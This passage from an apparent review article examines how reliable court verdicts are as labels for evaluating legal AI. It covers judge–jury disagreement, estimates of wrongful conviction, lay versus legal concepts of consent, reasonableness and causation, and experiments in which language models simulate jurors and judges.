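The formula doesn't distinguish between convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty. To separate them, Spencer fitted a statistical model that treats the true answer as an unobserved variable and also uses the ratings of the evidence. One version estimates that 28% of the defendants were truly not guilty. Juries convicted 25% of those and acquitted 14% of the guilty. Judges would have convicted about 37% of the not guilty and acquitted 2% of the guilty. Per 1,000 defendants, that comes to roughly:

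| | Jury | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Not guilty but convicted (of 280) | 70 | 105 |
| Guilty but acquitted (of 720) | 101 | 13 |
| All errors | 171 | 118 |

On these figures, about one in ten people whom juries convicted was not guilty. The judges' high estimated rate of wrongful conviction does not appear to result from the model comparing them with lenient juries. The rate hardly changed when Spencer reweighted the data so that juries convicted slightly more often than judges.

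However, these estimates are very uncertain. The 12-point gap in how often judges and juries convict defendants who are not guilty has a standard error of 10 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The model also assumes that judge and jury err independently in cases where the truth and the evidence ratings are the same, but misleading evidence could lead both to the same mistake. And it infers who was "truly" guilty from patterns in the verdicts and ratings, so it may classify a defendant as not guilty just because the evidence was thin.

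Spencer also warns that the 290 trials are not a representative sample, even of the four places they came from. The National Center for State Courts chose Los Angeles and Washington because they had many hung juries, Phoenix because of an unusual procedure for deadlocked juries, and the Bronx because it had many trials. The center also sampled cases at different rates in each place. The error rates therefore describe only those 290 trials and can't be generalized to American juries.

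### The same formula for a model and a court

If a language model gave the same verdict as the court in 77% of cases, the formula would again estimate that both are right 87% of the time, ten points above the model's score.

The most doubtful assumption is that the errors are independent. A judge and a jury at least weigh the witnesses separately, but a model usually reads the court's account of the facts. If the court believed a lying witness, that account will probably present the lie as fact, and the model will repeat the mistake. The model may also have learned from the same court's earlier rulings and picked up any bias they share. Far more than 2 of the 77 shared verdicts could then be wrong, which would make the lower rows of the first accuracy table realistic.

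The assumption of equal accuracy is also doubtful. If a court finds a violation in 77% of cases, a program that always answers "violation" will agree with it 77% of the time. The formula would give that program an accuracy of 87%, even though its answer never depends on the case. A researcher can use the formula to see what an agreement rate would imply under ideal conditions, but not to correct a model's score.

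### Simulated juries

If real verdicts are uncertain, researchers might try having models play the jurors. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) introduces JuryBench, a set of 500 invented criminal cases. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases to be controversial, and a practicing lawyer reviewed them. Each case has two versions of the defendant, one who fits a common stereotype and one who contradicts it, with the same alleged acts and evidence. Twenty models each played 12 jurors, whose politics ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The jurors chose a verdict from a list of possible charges, with and without a statement of about 15 sentences from the defendant. Wu compared the roughly 432,000 resulting decisions on a severity scale from 0 (not guilty) to 15.

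The statement left the severity unchanged in 68% to 86% of decisions, depending on the model. When it did change the severity, it often increased it, and 15 of the 20 models became harsher on average. Some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt. The average changes were small, from 0.55 points more lenient for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.59 points harsher for Qwen3.

The jurors' profiles mattered more consistently. Conservative jurors chose more severe verdicts than liberal ones, and for most models a statement helped more when the defendant's background suited the juror's politics. But the experiment's design was partly responsible. The prompt told the model that its role's background "may affect your decision", and one sample profile described a liberal juror as likely to emphasize defendants' rights. The results show that models can act out a political type, but they don't show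 how people of that type vote.

Wu also gave 25 of the cases to 12 Americans without legal training. They kept their verdict 70% of the time and became 0.29 points harsher on average, which is within the range of the models' results. But this comparison only measures how much verdicts changed, not whether people and models chose the same ones. It also can't test the effect of ideology, because nearly all the participants were politically moderate.

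JuryBench's simulated jurors each decide alone, without deliberating, whereas most American criminal juries must reach a unanimous verdict. If 12 jurors each had an independent 70% chance of voting guilty, they would all vote guilty only 1.4% of the time (0.7¹²). In the studies above, real juries convicted about 70% of defendants, and only 5.5% of the 1950s juries and 8.8% of the newer ones hung. To predict a jury's verdict from individual votes, a researcher needs to know how the two are related. *Measuring Fairness* (Barry Edwards, 2026) makes this relationship central to a proposed measure of fair trials.

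Having models discuss a case with each other doesn't solve the problem yet. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) had models re-enact the film in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. The most common result was a hung jury. The models played the lone dissenter recognizably, but the other jurors did not change their minds. Only Llama 4 Scout, which was not the strongest model on standard benchmarks, ever reached a verdict.

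### Lay or professional verdicts as the standard

One advantage of the jury's verdict as a label is that it decided the case. The judges in these studies gave only hypothetical verdicts, and may have taken less care over them. The jury's verdict is also the only sensible label for forecasting how a jury trial will end.

Juries also have a purpose besides accuracy. In *Duncan v. Louisiana* (1968), which Farrell and Givelber discuss, the US Supreme Court required states to offer jury trials in serious criminal cases to protect people from oppression by the government. The Court said a defendant might prefer the "common-sense judgment of a jury" to a judge's more trained but perhaps less sympathetic one. If a model is supposed to reflect a community's sense of when punishment is justified, a jury is the better standard, even where a judge would apply the law more exactly.

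Judges know the law better than jurors and can compare a case with the many other trials they have seen. They may also know things the jury never heard. That extra information can help them identify who committed the crime, but it makes their verdict a worse standard for a model meant to decide on the trial evidence alone. Juries normally give no reasons for their verdicts, but judges who sit without a jury often do, so researchers can check their reasoning.

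The choice also depends on how bad each kind of error is. In Spencer's estimates, judges would make fewer mistakes overall, with 88 fewer wrongful acquittals per 1,000 defendants but 35 more wrongful convictions. The jury's verdicts are therefore the better choice if one wrongful conviction is worse than about two and a half wrongful acquittals (88/35). Many people would put the ratio higher, and American criminal law treats convicting the innocent as far worse than acquitting the guilty. But the estimates have wide margins of error, so the real break-even ratio could be quite different.

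A researcher who has both verdicts could limit scoring to the trials where judge and jury agreed. If their errors were independent, about 98% of those shared verdicts would be correct, compared with 87% of all jury verdicts. The true figure is probably lower than 98% because judges and juries make some of the same errors. The method also discards most of the close cases, which are the ones that test judgment, and it requires a new study, since courts don't ordinarily record what the judge would have decided.

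## How often is a criminal verdict factually wrong?

A judge and a jury can agree on a verdict and both be wrong, since they hear the same witnesses. In 1998 a court convicted Sherman Townsend of a burglary in Minneapolis. No physical evidence connected Townsend to the house, and the people inside couldn't identify him, but a man from the neighborhood said he was certain he had seen Townsend run from it. Townsend later met the man in prison, and the man admitted that he was the burglar and had named Townsend to confuse the police. Levy (2026), in *April 29; National Registry*, reprints this account from the National Registry of Exonerations, a university project that documents wrongful convictions in the United States. Townsend received a full pardon in 2025.

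A conviction is *justified* if the evidence at trial proved guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and *true* if the defendant committed the crime. Townsend's conviction was false. Whether it was justified is debatable and depends on how much weight one confident and apparently neutral witness deserves.

A "guilty" label records that a judge or jury found the evidence sufficient, or that the defendant admitted the crime. That is usually good evidence that the verdict was both justified and true, but the label doesn't directly record either. Researchers need justified verdicts to test how well a model weighs evidence, and true ones to test whether it can work out what happened.

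### The errors we know about

The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 3,646 exonerations from 1989 through 2024. The Registry's 2025 report, excerpted in The Charles Smith Blog's *National Registry of Exonerations* (2026), counts 97 for 2025 as of April 6, 2026. This was the lowest total in any annual report since 2013, but it will rise as the Registry learns of more cases. The 2024 total has already grown from 147 to 158.

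These figures leave out most people cleared in groups after police or laboratory scandals. Roach (2025), in *The United States*, puts their number at just under 36,000 since 1995, about ten times the Registry's count of people cleared individually.

The Registry also records what contributed to each wrongful conviction. Most cases involve several factors, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Contributing factor | Share of the 147 exonerations first reported for 2024 |
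|---|---|
| Perjury or false accusation | 72% |
| Official misconduct | 71% |
| Inadequate legal defense | 33% |
| False or misleading forensic evidence | 29% |
| Mistaken witness identification | 26% |
| False confession | 15% |

In 2025, 72% of the cases involved official misconduct, and the share with bad forensic evidence rose to 40%. The most common misconduct was withholding evidence that would have helped the defense, which happened in 55 of the 97 cases. In 32% of the cases, there had been no crime. For example, a death might have been an accident, or the police might have planted the drugs.

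According to the National Registry of Exonerations' *Interpreting Registry Data*, a convicted person is exonerated only if officials re-examine the evidence and lift all consequences of the conviction. An authorized official must also declare the person innocent, or the person must receive a full pardon, an acquittal or a dismissal of the charges after new evidence of innocence emerges. That evidence doesn't have to be the official reason for the decision. An exoneration is therefore strong evidence of innocence, but some exonerated people may be guilty.

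Other institutions use "exoneration" differently. NYU Law's *Exoneration Common Usage Unintended Consequences* (2026) discusses a court's complaint that a district attorney's office had created a "false impression" that all the convictions it agreed to undo were exonerations. English courts ask whether a conviction is safe, not whether the defendant is innocent, so a researcher can't treat every overturned English conviction as a factual error.

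A failed appeal does not show that a conviction is factually correct either. In *Judging Innocence*, Garrett studied the first 200 Americans exonerated by DNA testing, all of whom had been convicted of rape or murder. In the cases without a death sentence, courts had reversed 9% of the convictions before the DNA results. The rate was 10% in comparable cases without DNA testing, so being innocent did not noticeably help people win an appeal. According to the University of Virginia, courts refused 9% of the innocent appellants a new trial because they considered the evidence of guilt "overwhelming".

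### Estimating the errors we don't know about

Dividing the known exonerations by all convictions gives an error rate that is far too low, because nobody re-examines most convictions. Justice Antonin Scalia relied on such a calculation in *Kansas v. Marsh* (2006) to put the error rate at 0.027%. *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien et al., 2014) calls this claim "silly", because the known exonerations came almost entirely from a small subset of murder and rape cases, while the calculation divided them by convictions for all felonies, including car theft and tax evasion.

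Gross and colleagues studied death sentences because lawyers and courts keep re-examining those cases as long as the prisoner may be executed. Of the 7,482 people sentenced to death between 1973 and 2004, 117 (1.6%) were exonerated in proceedings that began by the end of 2004. But many of the others had arrived on death row only recently. More than a third had their death sentences replaced with prison sentences, after which they were exonerated at about an eighth of the death-row rate.

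To correct for this, Gross and colleagues used *survival analysis*, a method that medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. Suppose 1,000 people are sentenced to death and 20 are exonerated in the first decade. Another 500 then move to ordinary prison sentences, leaving 480 on death row, and 10 of those are exonerated in the second decade. The simple share is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. But someone who stays on death row has a 980/1,000 × 470/480 chance, or about 96%, of not being exonerated in either decade. The estimated exoneration rate is therefore about 4%.

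With the real data, the same method gives 4.1% after 21.4 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%. It assumes that the people who left death row would have been exonerated as often as those who stayed. Gross and colleagues tested this by assuming that none of the executed prisoners would have been exonerated. The result is still 4.1% if the resentenced prisoners were 1.77 times as likely to be exonerated as the whole group, whose rate was 2.2%:

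2.2% + 48.3% × (1.77 × 2.2%) ≈ 4.1%

Here 48.3% is the share of prisoners who were resentenced. If they were only as likely to be exonerated as the whole group, the total would be about 3.3%. Gross and colleagues think the higher multiple is reasonable because courts are more willing to lift a death sentence when they doubt the prisoner's guilt. Gross and colleagues also assume that every innocent prisoner who stays on death row long enough is exonerated, so the estimate is too low if some never are. "At least 4.1%" is therefore a plausible estimate, but not a guaranteed minimum.

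The other main estimate comes from biological evidence that survived by chance. In the 1970s and 1980s, the Virginia forensic scientist Mary Jane Burton and the people she trained attached swabs and cuttings to their paper files. These samples survived after the state destroyed most other evidence, and laboratories later tested them whether or not the convicted person claimed to be innocent. *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Conviction* (Walsh, Hussemann and colleagues, 2017) compared the results with court files. Among 231 convictions that involved sexual assault and had a usable DNA result, the evidence supported a claim of innocence in 29, or 12.6%. Adjusting for cases without a usable result gives an estimate of 11.6%.

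Walsh and colleagues call the 12.6% an upper bound, because missing DNA doesn't always mean innocence. In one rape case, a man's DNA was absent from the evidence, but his codefendant testified that both had taken part, and a medical expert said the man might have been impotent. After reading the court files, the researchers stopped counting 14 convictions as probably wrongful. The sample is also small, so chance could shift the estimate by about four percentage points either way.

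Neither estimate applies to crime in general. Police and prosecutors may pursue murders on weaker evidence than other crimes, which would make errors more common, but Gross and colleagues know of no data that test this. The Virginia cases predate routine DNA testing, which would now clear some suspects before trial. Walsh and colleagues cautiously suggest that their result may extend to other states because Virginia's felony dismissal rate did not differ significantly from theirs, but a dismissal rate is weak evidence about wrongful convictions. No comparable estimate exists for theft, fraud or minor assault, which rarely leave evidence that can show decades later whether the convicted person was guilty.

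Even less is known about wrongful acquittals. American prosecutors can't appeal an acquittal and generally can't retry the person for the same offense, so they have little reason to keep investigating. No registry lists the guilty people who were acquitted. Spencer's model suggests that juries acquit more guilty people than they convict innocent ones, but nobody can check that estimate case by case.

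### Innocent people who plead guilty

Most felony convictions follow a guilty plea, but only about a quarter of the people in the Registry had pleaded guilty. Among people exonerated by DNA, 11% had, according to the Innocence Project's *Research Resources*. Pleas often bring shorter sentences, so there is less reason to reopen these cases. Courts also usually accept pleas without hearing evidence, which leaves less to re-examine. The low percentages therefore don't show that guilty pleas are more reliable than trials.

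An innocent person can have good reasons to plead guilty. Texas courts twice sentenced Kerry Max Cook to death for a murder in Tyler. In 1999, after winning a new trial, Cook pleaded guilty in exchange for immediate release. Two months later, a test matched DNA from the victim's underwear to a former lover of hers. The state's highest criminal court declared Cook innocent in 2024.

Some people plead guilty before anyone has checked whether there was a crime. In Harris County, Texas, nearly 140 people were cleared of drug possession between 2013 and 2016, mostly after laboratory tests found no illegal drugs in what they had been carrying. Many had already pleaded guilty. A researcher building a dataset of drug convictions could find such errors by comparing each plea with the laboratory report, where one exists, but few other crimes can be checked so simply.

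### How false convictions distort a score

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 convictions and 4% of them are false, so 960 defendants are guilty and 40 are innocent. The labels are all "guilty". A third model, besides one that copies the court and one that always knows the truth, identifies 30 of the innocent defendants but wrongly clears 20 guilty ones:

| Model | Agrees with the court | Agrees with the truth |
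|---|---|---|
| Copies the court | 100% | 96% |
| Always knows the truth | 96% | 100% |
| Identifies some innocent defendants | 95% | 97% |

The third model gets the lowest score, although it is right more often than the court. A model also needs no skill to match the court here, because it can always answer "guilty". Adding acquittals would penalize a model that does this, but it wouldn't correct the 40 false labels.

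Courts' errors aren't random. Courts make them when false evidence looks convincing, and the same evidence may lead a model to the same wrong answer. These errors could therefore distort comparisons between models more than random errors would. Suppose each yes-or-no label had a 4% chance of being wrong, whatever the model answered. A model that is right about the truth 90% of the time would agree with 86.8% of the labels (0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.04), and a model that is right 80% of the time would agree with 77.6%, so the better model would still score higher.

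### How false evidence gets into the model's input

A judgment in Townsend's case would probably have included a sentence like "A neighbor saw the defendant run from the house". A model that reads only the judgment can't discover that the neighbor was lying. The judgment also can't include evidence that the police withheld. Appeals decisions can have the same defect. Roach cites a book by the appeals judge Jerome Frank and Barbara Frank, who explained that an appeals court must accept the testimony of prosecution witnesses as true even if it suspects that they lied.

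A model could still assign lower probabilities to convictions that rest on unreliable kinds of evidence. It might give a conviction based on a single identification by a stranger an 85% chance of being correct, and one based on several independent kinds of evidence a 99% chance. Those probabilities could be well calibrated without showing which convictions were false.

Making models more suspicious is also difficult. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, argue that the facts in criminal judgments mostly repeat the prosecution's story. They tested models on 3,412 South Korean judgments, including real acquittals, and had the same model also play a defense lawyer who challenged its reasoning at each step. These are the results for three small models:

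| Model | Acquitted defendants called guilty, without → with lawyer | Convicted defendants called not guilty, without → with lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 17% | 10% → 31% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90% → 30% | 1% → 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% → 46% | 45% → 19% |

For Qwen and Gemma, the lawyer prevented many false "guilty" answers but also led the models to clear many people whom the courts had convicted. For Llama, the lawyer had the opposite effect. The lawyer barely helped GPT-4.1 mini, which still called 58% of the acquitted defendants guilty. All these models are now dated. The labels are the courts' verdicts, so the experiment shows how readily models accept an accusation, not whether they can detect a false conviction.

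### What a corrected dataset would need

To test whether a model can determine if a defendant was guilty, a researcher should show it only the original evidence, such as trial transcripts, police statements and laboratory reports, and label each case using later evidence of guilt or innocence. The dataset must include defendants whose guilt the later evidence confirmed, or a model could score 100% by always answering "innocent". It should also keep the court's verdict as a separate label, because the evidence at trial may have justified a false conviction.

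No published dataset appears to meet all these requirements. The Virginia study comes closest, because it links court records to DNA results that confirm some convictions and undermine others. Its data on 714 convictions are archived as *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Convictions, Virginia, 1973-1987*. But the dataset contains at most 67 coded facts from each court file, such as whether the defendant had an alibi. A language model would need the underlying documents, and detailed files survived for only 432 of the convictions.

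More text is available for DNA exonerations. Researchers have obtained transcripts for 207 of the 234 trials among the first 250 cases, but there is no matching set of guilty defendants. Garrett found 63 people whose guilt later DNA testing had confirmed, but only 36 of their cases had written court decisions. That was too few for his statistical comparison, though it might be enough for a small pilot test if the trial transcripts still exist.

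Other datasets solve only part of the problem. *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* (2022) added 462 innocent people to the Chinese criminal data, which had none. Prosecutors had decided not to charge them, so they are not examples of wrongful conviction. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) uses trials at London's Old Bailey from 1674 to 1913. The records contain a lot of direct testimony, but later evidence that could correct the verdicts hardly ever exists. *AR-BENCH*, the test of finding errors in judgments, takes the sums of money that determine a sentence from the judgments themselves, so any sum the court got wrong is also wrong in the answer key.

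Contamination would be a problem even with a complete dataset. Exonerations attract news coverage, books and films, so a model may recognize Cook's case, even with the names changed, and recall from its training data that he was innocent. Unpublished results from old evidence, such as the samples in Burton's files, would make a better test if researchers kept them private until they had tested the models.

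## Do courts and ordinary people mean the same by consent, reasonableness and causation?

A 1990s Pepsi commercial offered prizes in exchange for points from the company's drinks and showed a Harrier fighter jet as one of them. John Leonard tried to claim the jet and sued when the company refused. In *Leonard v. Pepsico* (1999), Judge Kimba Wood dismissed the case because "no reasonable, objective person" would have understood the commercial as an offer. The label records a loss for Leonard, but it depends on what the judge thought ordinary viewers would understand, and she did not ask any viewers.

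Many legal rules refer to ordinary judgment through phrases such as "a reasonable person" or "ordinary meaning". Researchers can therefore build a rival answer key by surveying the public. Juries already bring lay views into court, but each jury sees only one version of a case. In an experiment, researchers can change a single detail and see whether people's answers change. Knobe and Shapiro, in *Proximate Cause Explained* (2021), call this approach *experimental jurisprudence*. Many of its results support the *folk law thesis* that legal concepts share many features with the everyday concepts of the same name.

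### Consent after a lie

In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers (2020) gave each of 604 people one of three stories about a lie. In one story, Brett lets a professor examine him in front of medical students because he wants to do something useful. Some participants read that the professor promised to examine Brett's abdomen but examined his ears. Others read that the professor promised the students would learn something new, though they already knew the material. Participants thought the lie about the students mattered more to Brett, yet they saw more consent after that lie than after the lie about the examination. Stories about a tattoo and a purchase gave similar results.

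Sommers concludes that most people think a lie undermines consent if it concerns the essence of what someone agreed to, even if that person cares more about something else. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) points out that this explanation needs an independent measure of "essence". If researchers identify the essence of an act by asking which lies undermine consent to it, their reasoning is circular.

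People's judgments of consent seem to depend on why someone said yes, not only on whether they did. Sommers had 111 people read about a woman who agreed to sex either because a man lied about being married or because he threatened to reveal her secret. They rated her consent at 76 out of 100 after the lie but only 31 after the threat.

Legal theorists usually hold that any lie that matters to the decision undermines consent. Courts have often applied an older distinction between *fraud in the factum*, a lie about what the act is, and *fraud in the inducement*, a lie about a reason for agreeing to it. Under this distinction, only the first kind defeats consent, and ordinary people roughly agree. The public's view of consent is therefore closer to some court rulings than to the theory that critics use against those rulings.

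### What counts as reasonable

Lawyers disagree about whether "reasonable" describes what people usually do or what they ought to do. *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (Tobia, 2018) found that ordinary people's judgments tend to fall between the two. Tobia asked 48 people for the reasonable quantity of twenty things, such as the calories a person eats in a day. For 17 of them, the average answer lay between other people's estimates of the usual quantity and the ideal one. Chance would produce about seven. In a later experiment with legal examples, participants put the average delay before a criminal trial at 17 weeks, the ideal at 7 and the reasonable at 10.

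The wording of a survey question can therefore change the label. If a defendant waited 12 weeks, a researcher will record the delay as acceptable after asking whether it is longer than usual, but as excessive after asking whether it is longer than reasonable. The averages may fall in between because each person combines the usual and the ideal, or because some people name the usual quantity and others the ideal one. A soft label would show which explanation is right, because it keeps the whole spread of answers.

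In negligence law, many textbooks emphasize costs. Under the *Hand formula*, named after Judge Learned Hand, a person is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. If a $50 precaution removes a 1% chance of a $10,000 loss, the expected harm is $100, so skipping the precaution is careless even if everyone else skips it.

*The Empirical Reasonable Person* (Jaeger, 2021) tested whether lay people judge reasonableness by weighing costs and benefits. Participants read about accidents and rated the defendant's negligence on a 21-point scale. They rated a defendant who skipped a precaution 4.98 points more negligent when 90% of people took it than when 10% did. Whether the precaution was worth its cost changed the rating by only 1.11 points, which could have been chance. *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* (Tobia, 2026) also concludes from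 recent studies that ordinary people don't judge reasonableness by an intuitive cost-benefit analysis.

### Who caused the harm

Knobe and Shapiro describe an experiment about a university receptionist who keeps pens on a desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both usually do. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant didn't. Either one could have prevented the problem by leaving a pen, so the difference in participants' judgments must come from the professor's breaking a rule.

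Courts seem to reason similarly about *proximate cause*, the requirement that an act be closely enough connected to a harm for the person to be liable. In 1924 William Markowitz illegally sold an air rifle to a 13-year-old. The boy's mother hid it, but he found it six months later, and while he and a friend were shooting at a target, a shot blinded a younger child in one eye. A New York court held Markowitz liable despite these later events. Knobe and Shapiro argue that in such cases people first judge whether the act was wrong, then whether it caused the harm, and finally whether the person should pay. If they are right, lay people and judges often agree about causation, and it is a mistake to treat causation as purely factual.

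Courts and the public disagree on the meaning of some statutes. A federal law requires at least 20 years in prison for a drug dealer if a death "results from" the drugs. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man had died after taking heroin along with several other drugs, and experts could not say that he would have lived without the heroin. The Supreme Court held that in ordinary English a death "results from" a drug only if it would not have happened without the drug. In *Ordinary Causation*, Macleod (2019) tested the Court's readings of this and similar laws on a nationally representative sample of nearly 1,500 people eligible for jury service. Their use of causal language contradicted the Court's account of ordinary meaning.

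### The same experiments on language models

Surveys cost money, so models would be useful if they could stand in for the public. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) tested this by repeating three human studies on seven or eight models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experiments produced nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Each session showed the model only one version of one story, so it could not adjust its answers to match those it gave for another version. In the main runs, the prompt told the model to play a particular person, such as a 61-year-old homeowner with a high school education.

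One of the studies was Jaeger's. Another was Sommers's purchase story, in which a customer wants reward points and hardly cares what he buys, and the clerk lies about either the item or the points. The table gives the change in the average rating:

| Change in the story | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Most people take the precaution, instead of few (negligence, 21-point scale) | +4.98 | +9.71 |
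| The precaution is worth its cost, instead of too expensive (negligence, 21-point scale) | +1.11 | +4.41 |
| The lie is about the points, instead of the item (consent, 7-point scale) | +1.04 | +0.35 |
| The same change (how much the lie mattered, 7-point scale) | +0.85 | +1.40 |

The models' ratings moved in the same direction as people's in every row. Like people, and contrary to the textbooks, every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro gave custom more weight than cost and saw more consent after the lie that mattered more.

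The effects differed in size between people and the models. Custom had 4.5 times as much effect as cost on people's ratings but only 2.2 times as much on the models', so the models were closer to the textbooks than people were. Arbel suggests that Jaeger's study may have been too small to detect a real effect of cost, but that can't fully explain the gap, because the top of the study's 95% confidence interval for that effect is about 2.6 points, well below the models' 4.41.

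The consent ratings would cause even more trouble in an answer key. After the lie about the points, people's average rating was 4.72, above the scale's midpoint of 4, while the models' was 2.42. Arbel counts this result as a successful replication, but a researcher who converted the averages into yes-or-no labels would record "consent" for people and "no consent" for the models.

The third study, by Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, concerned a consumer who was told there were no fees and then found a $2.99 fee in the fine print. Lay people were more likely than respondents from elite law schools to expect a court to enforce the fee. Every model rated the fee highest on enforceability, lower on consent and lowest on fairness. Both human groups gave the same ranking, so the ranking doesn't show which group the models resemble. Five of the eight models gave ratings closer to the lay group's and three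 gave ratings closer to the law school group's, a split that chance could easily produce.

### Can a model be evidence of what people think?

Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, object to judges using models to find the ordinary meaning of legal texts. They argue that inferring ordinary meaning always involves discretion, that legal terms involve value judgments, and that crowdsourced meanings have no democratic legitimacy. Arbel would have judges use models only to check their own intuitions, and would let the parties challenge the choice of model and prompt. This partly answers the objection about discretion, since a lawyer can challenge a published prompt more easily than a judge's private intuition, but it doesn't explain why the public's view should have authority. Legitimacy matters less for a researcher's answer key, which isn't used to decide cases, but the researcher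 still has to make the value judgments.

Another problem is that models learn from statutes, judgments and textbooks as well as ordinary conversation, and companies then train them to be polite and cautious. Arbel thinks the huge amount of informal online argument in the data is an advantage, but suspects that the later training lowered the consent ratings. Comparing models before and after that training would test this.

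Legal texts might also explain why the models matched people on consent. Arbel argues that a model repeating legal doctrine would have given the opposite answer. But the distinction between fraud in the factum and fraud in the inducement leads to the same answer that ordinary people gave, and a model could have learned it from a law book.

The results also depend on the prompt. When Arbel removed the instruction to play a particular person, the effect of custom fell from 2.2 to 1.3 times the effect of cost. Researchers can choose the model and prompt that best match human answers, but the best match varied between studies, with Mistral Medium closest on negligence and Grok-4-Fast closest on consent. So a good match on one question doesn't show which model to trust on a question that people haven't answered.

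The models' training data may also include the human studies, which all appeared in 2020 or 2021. Using separate sessions prevents a model from comparing two versions of a story, but it could still recognize the story and reproduce the direction of the published effect. The models clearly didn't copy the published numbers, but Arbel acknowledges that leakage remains possible. A cleaner test would use new stories and record the models' answers before surveying people.

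### When the public's answer should replace the court's

Some legal standards depend on what people think, such as whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer. For these, a good survey makes a better label than a judge's guess, but the researcher still needs a cutoff. If a survey had found that 20% of teenagers took the Pepsi commercial seriously, the researcher would still have to decide whether that was enough for Leonard to win.

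A survey can also refute a court's reason without showing that its result was wrong. Justice Ginsburg agreed with the outcome in *Burrage* but relied on the principle that courts should read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favor. Macleod's findings are therefore a good reason to change a label for what "results from" ordinarily means, but not necessarily the label for who should have won.

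The public's answer should not replace the court's when the law is meant to improve on common practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. Few tugs carried radios at the time, so a lay standard based on custom might have excused the owner. Judge Hand's court still held the owner liable because a whole industry can be careless.

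Sommers likewise opposes making the law follow the lay view of consent. Consent is supposed to let people decide for themselves what matters, and the lay view discounts what mattered most to Brett. The legal scholars Paul Robinson and Joshua Kleinfeld, whom Sommers discusses, argue that people are less willing to obey laws that seem unfair to them. That gives lawmakers a good reason to learn what the public thinks, but the public can still be wrong, and it is rarely unanimous. Between an eighth and a half of Sommers's participants rejected the majority's view that agreement obtained by deception can be real consent.

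Standards such as negligence combine what people do with what they ought to do, so researchers should record both the court's answer and the public's. Suppose the two agree in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and differ in 20. Two models with the same score against the court could have very different faults:

| Model | Matches the court | Matches most people |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong only where the public disagrees with the court | 80% | 100% |
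| Wrong only where the public agrees with the court | 80% | 60% |

The first model seems to be applying a lay standard, which is a mistake only if the prompt asked about the law. The second model's errors are more worrying because judges and the public agree on the 20 cases it gets wrong. To test whether the first model can apply the legal standard, a researcher can ask it separately what a court would decide and what most people would say. If it gives the public's answer to both questions in the 20 disputed cases, its answers about the law probably reflect common opinion instead.

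## When judges depart from the written law, which should a model match?

Courts can depart from the written law as well as from public opinion. Departures from the law are hard to detect in real cases, because lawyers disagree about what the law required and no two cases have the same facts. Some legal scholars have therefore given judges realistic case files in which the law favors one answer, changing only a few details between versions. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran then gave the same files to language models.

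### The war crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from the case of Momčilo Perišić. Perišić led the Yugoslav army's general staff during the wars of the 1990s and supported a Bosnian Serb army that attacked Muslim civilians. A United Nations tribunal convicted him of aiding that army's crimes. The tribunal's appeals judges overturned the conviction in 2013 because prosecutors had not proved that he "specifically directed" his help toward those crimes.

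In the experiment, 31 judges each had to decide whether to affirm or reverse the conviction, and the main legal question was whether the law requires such specific direction. Half received a real precedent that rejected the requirement, which supported affirming. The other half received one that accepted it, which supported reversing. The researchers also replaced Perišić with one of two invented defendants. Ante Horvat, a Croat, regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal.

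Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, repeated the experiment with 91 students from elite US law schools. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran ran it 100 times on GPT-4o, 25 times for each version. These are the shares that affirmed the conviction, calculated from the figures in *Judge AI*:

| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges | Law students | GPT-4o |
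|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming | Horvat (sympathetic) | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Affirming | Vuković (unsympathetic) | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversing | Horvat (sympathetic) | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversing | Vuković (unsympathetic) | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Posner and Saran describe the students and the model as formalists and the judges as realists. *Formalism* is the view that judges should decide cases by applying statutes and precedents, whatever they think of the result. *Legal realism* holds that judges' decisions also depend on their morals, politics and sympathies, even when their written reasons mention only the law. The first row shows the difference between the two views most clearly, because the precedent favored affirming and sympathy for Horvat favored reversing. Most judges reversed, while nearly all the students and every run of GPT-4o affirmed. None of the judges mentioned sympathy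 in their written reasons, which also fits the realist account.

But most of the evidence that sympathy swayed the judges comes from that one row, and there were only about eight judges per row. When the precedent supported reversing, the judges treated the two defendants almost alike. They also affirmed Horvat's conviction twice as often when the precedent opposed affirming as when it supported affirming, which neither formalism nor realism explains. GPT-4o was formalist only by comparison with the judges, because it still affirmed about three quarters of the time when the precedent supported reversing. The precedent was persuasive, not binding, so this was not strictly an error. Posner and Saran suspect the model leaned toward affirming because real appeals courts usually affirm.

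*Judges in the Lab* describes a larger version with 299 judges from seven countries. Precedent again had a barely detectable effect, estimated to be smaller than that of the defendant's irrelevant traits. The judges' weak response to this kind of precedent is therefore better established than the exact pattern in the table.

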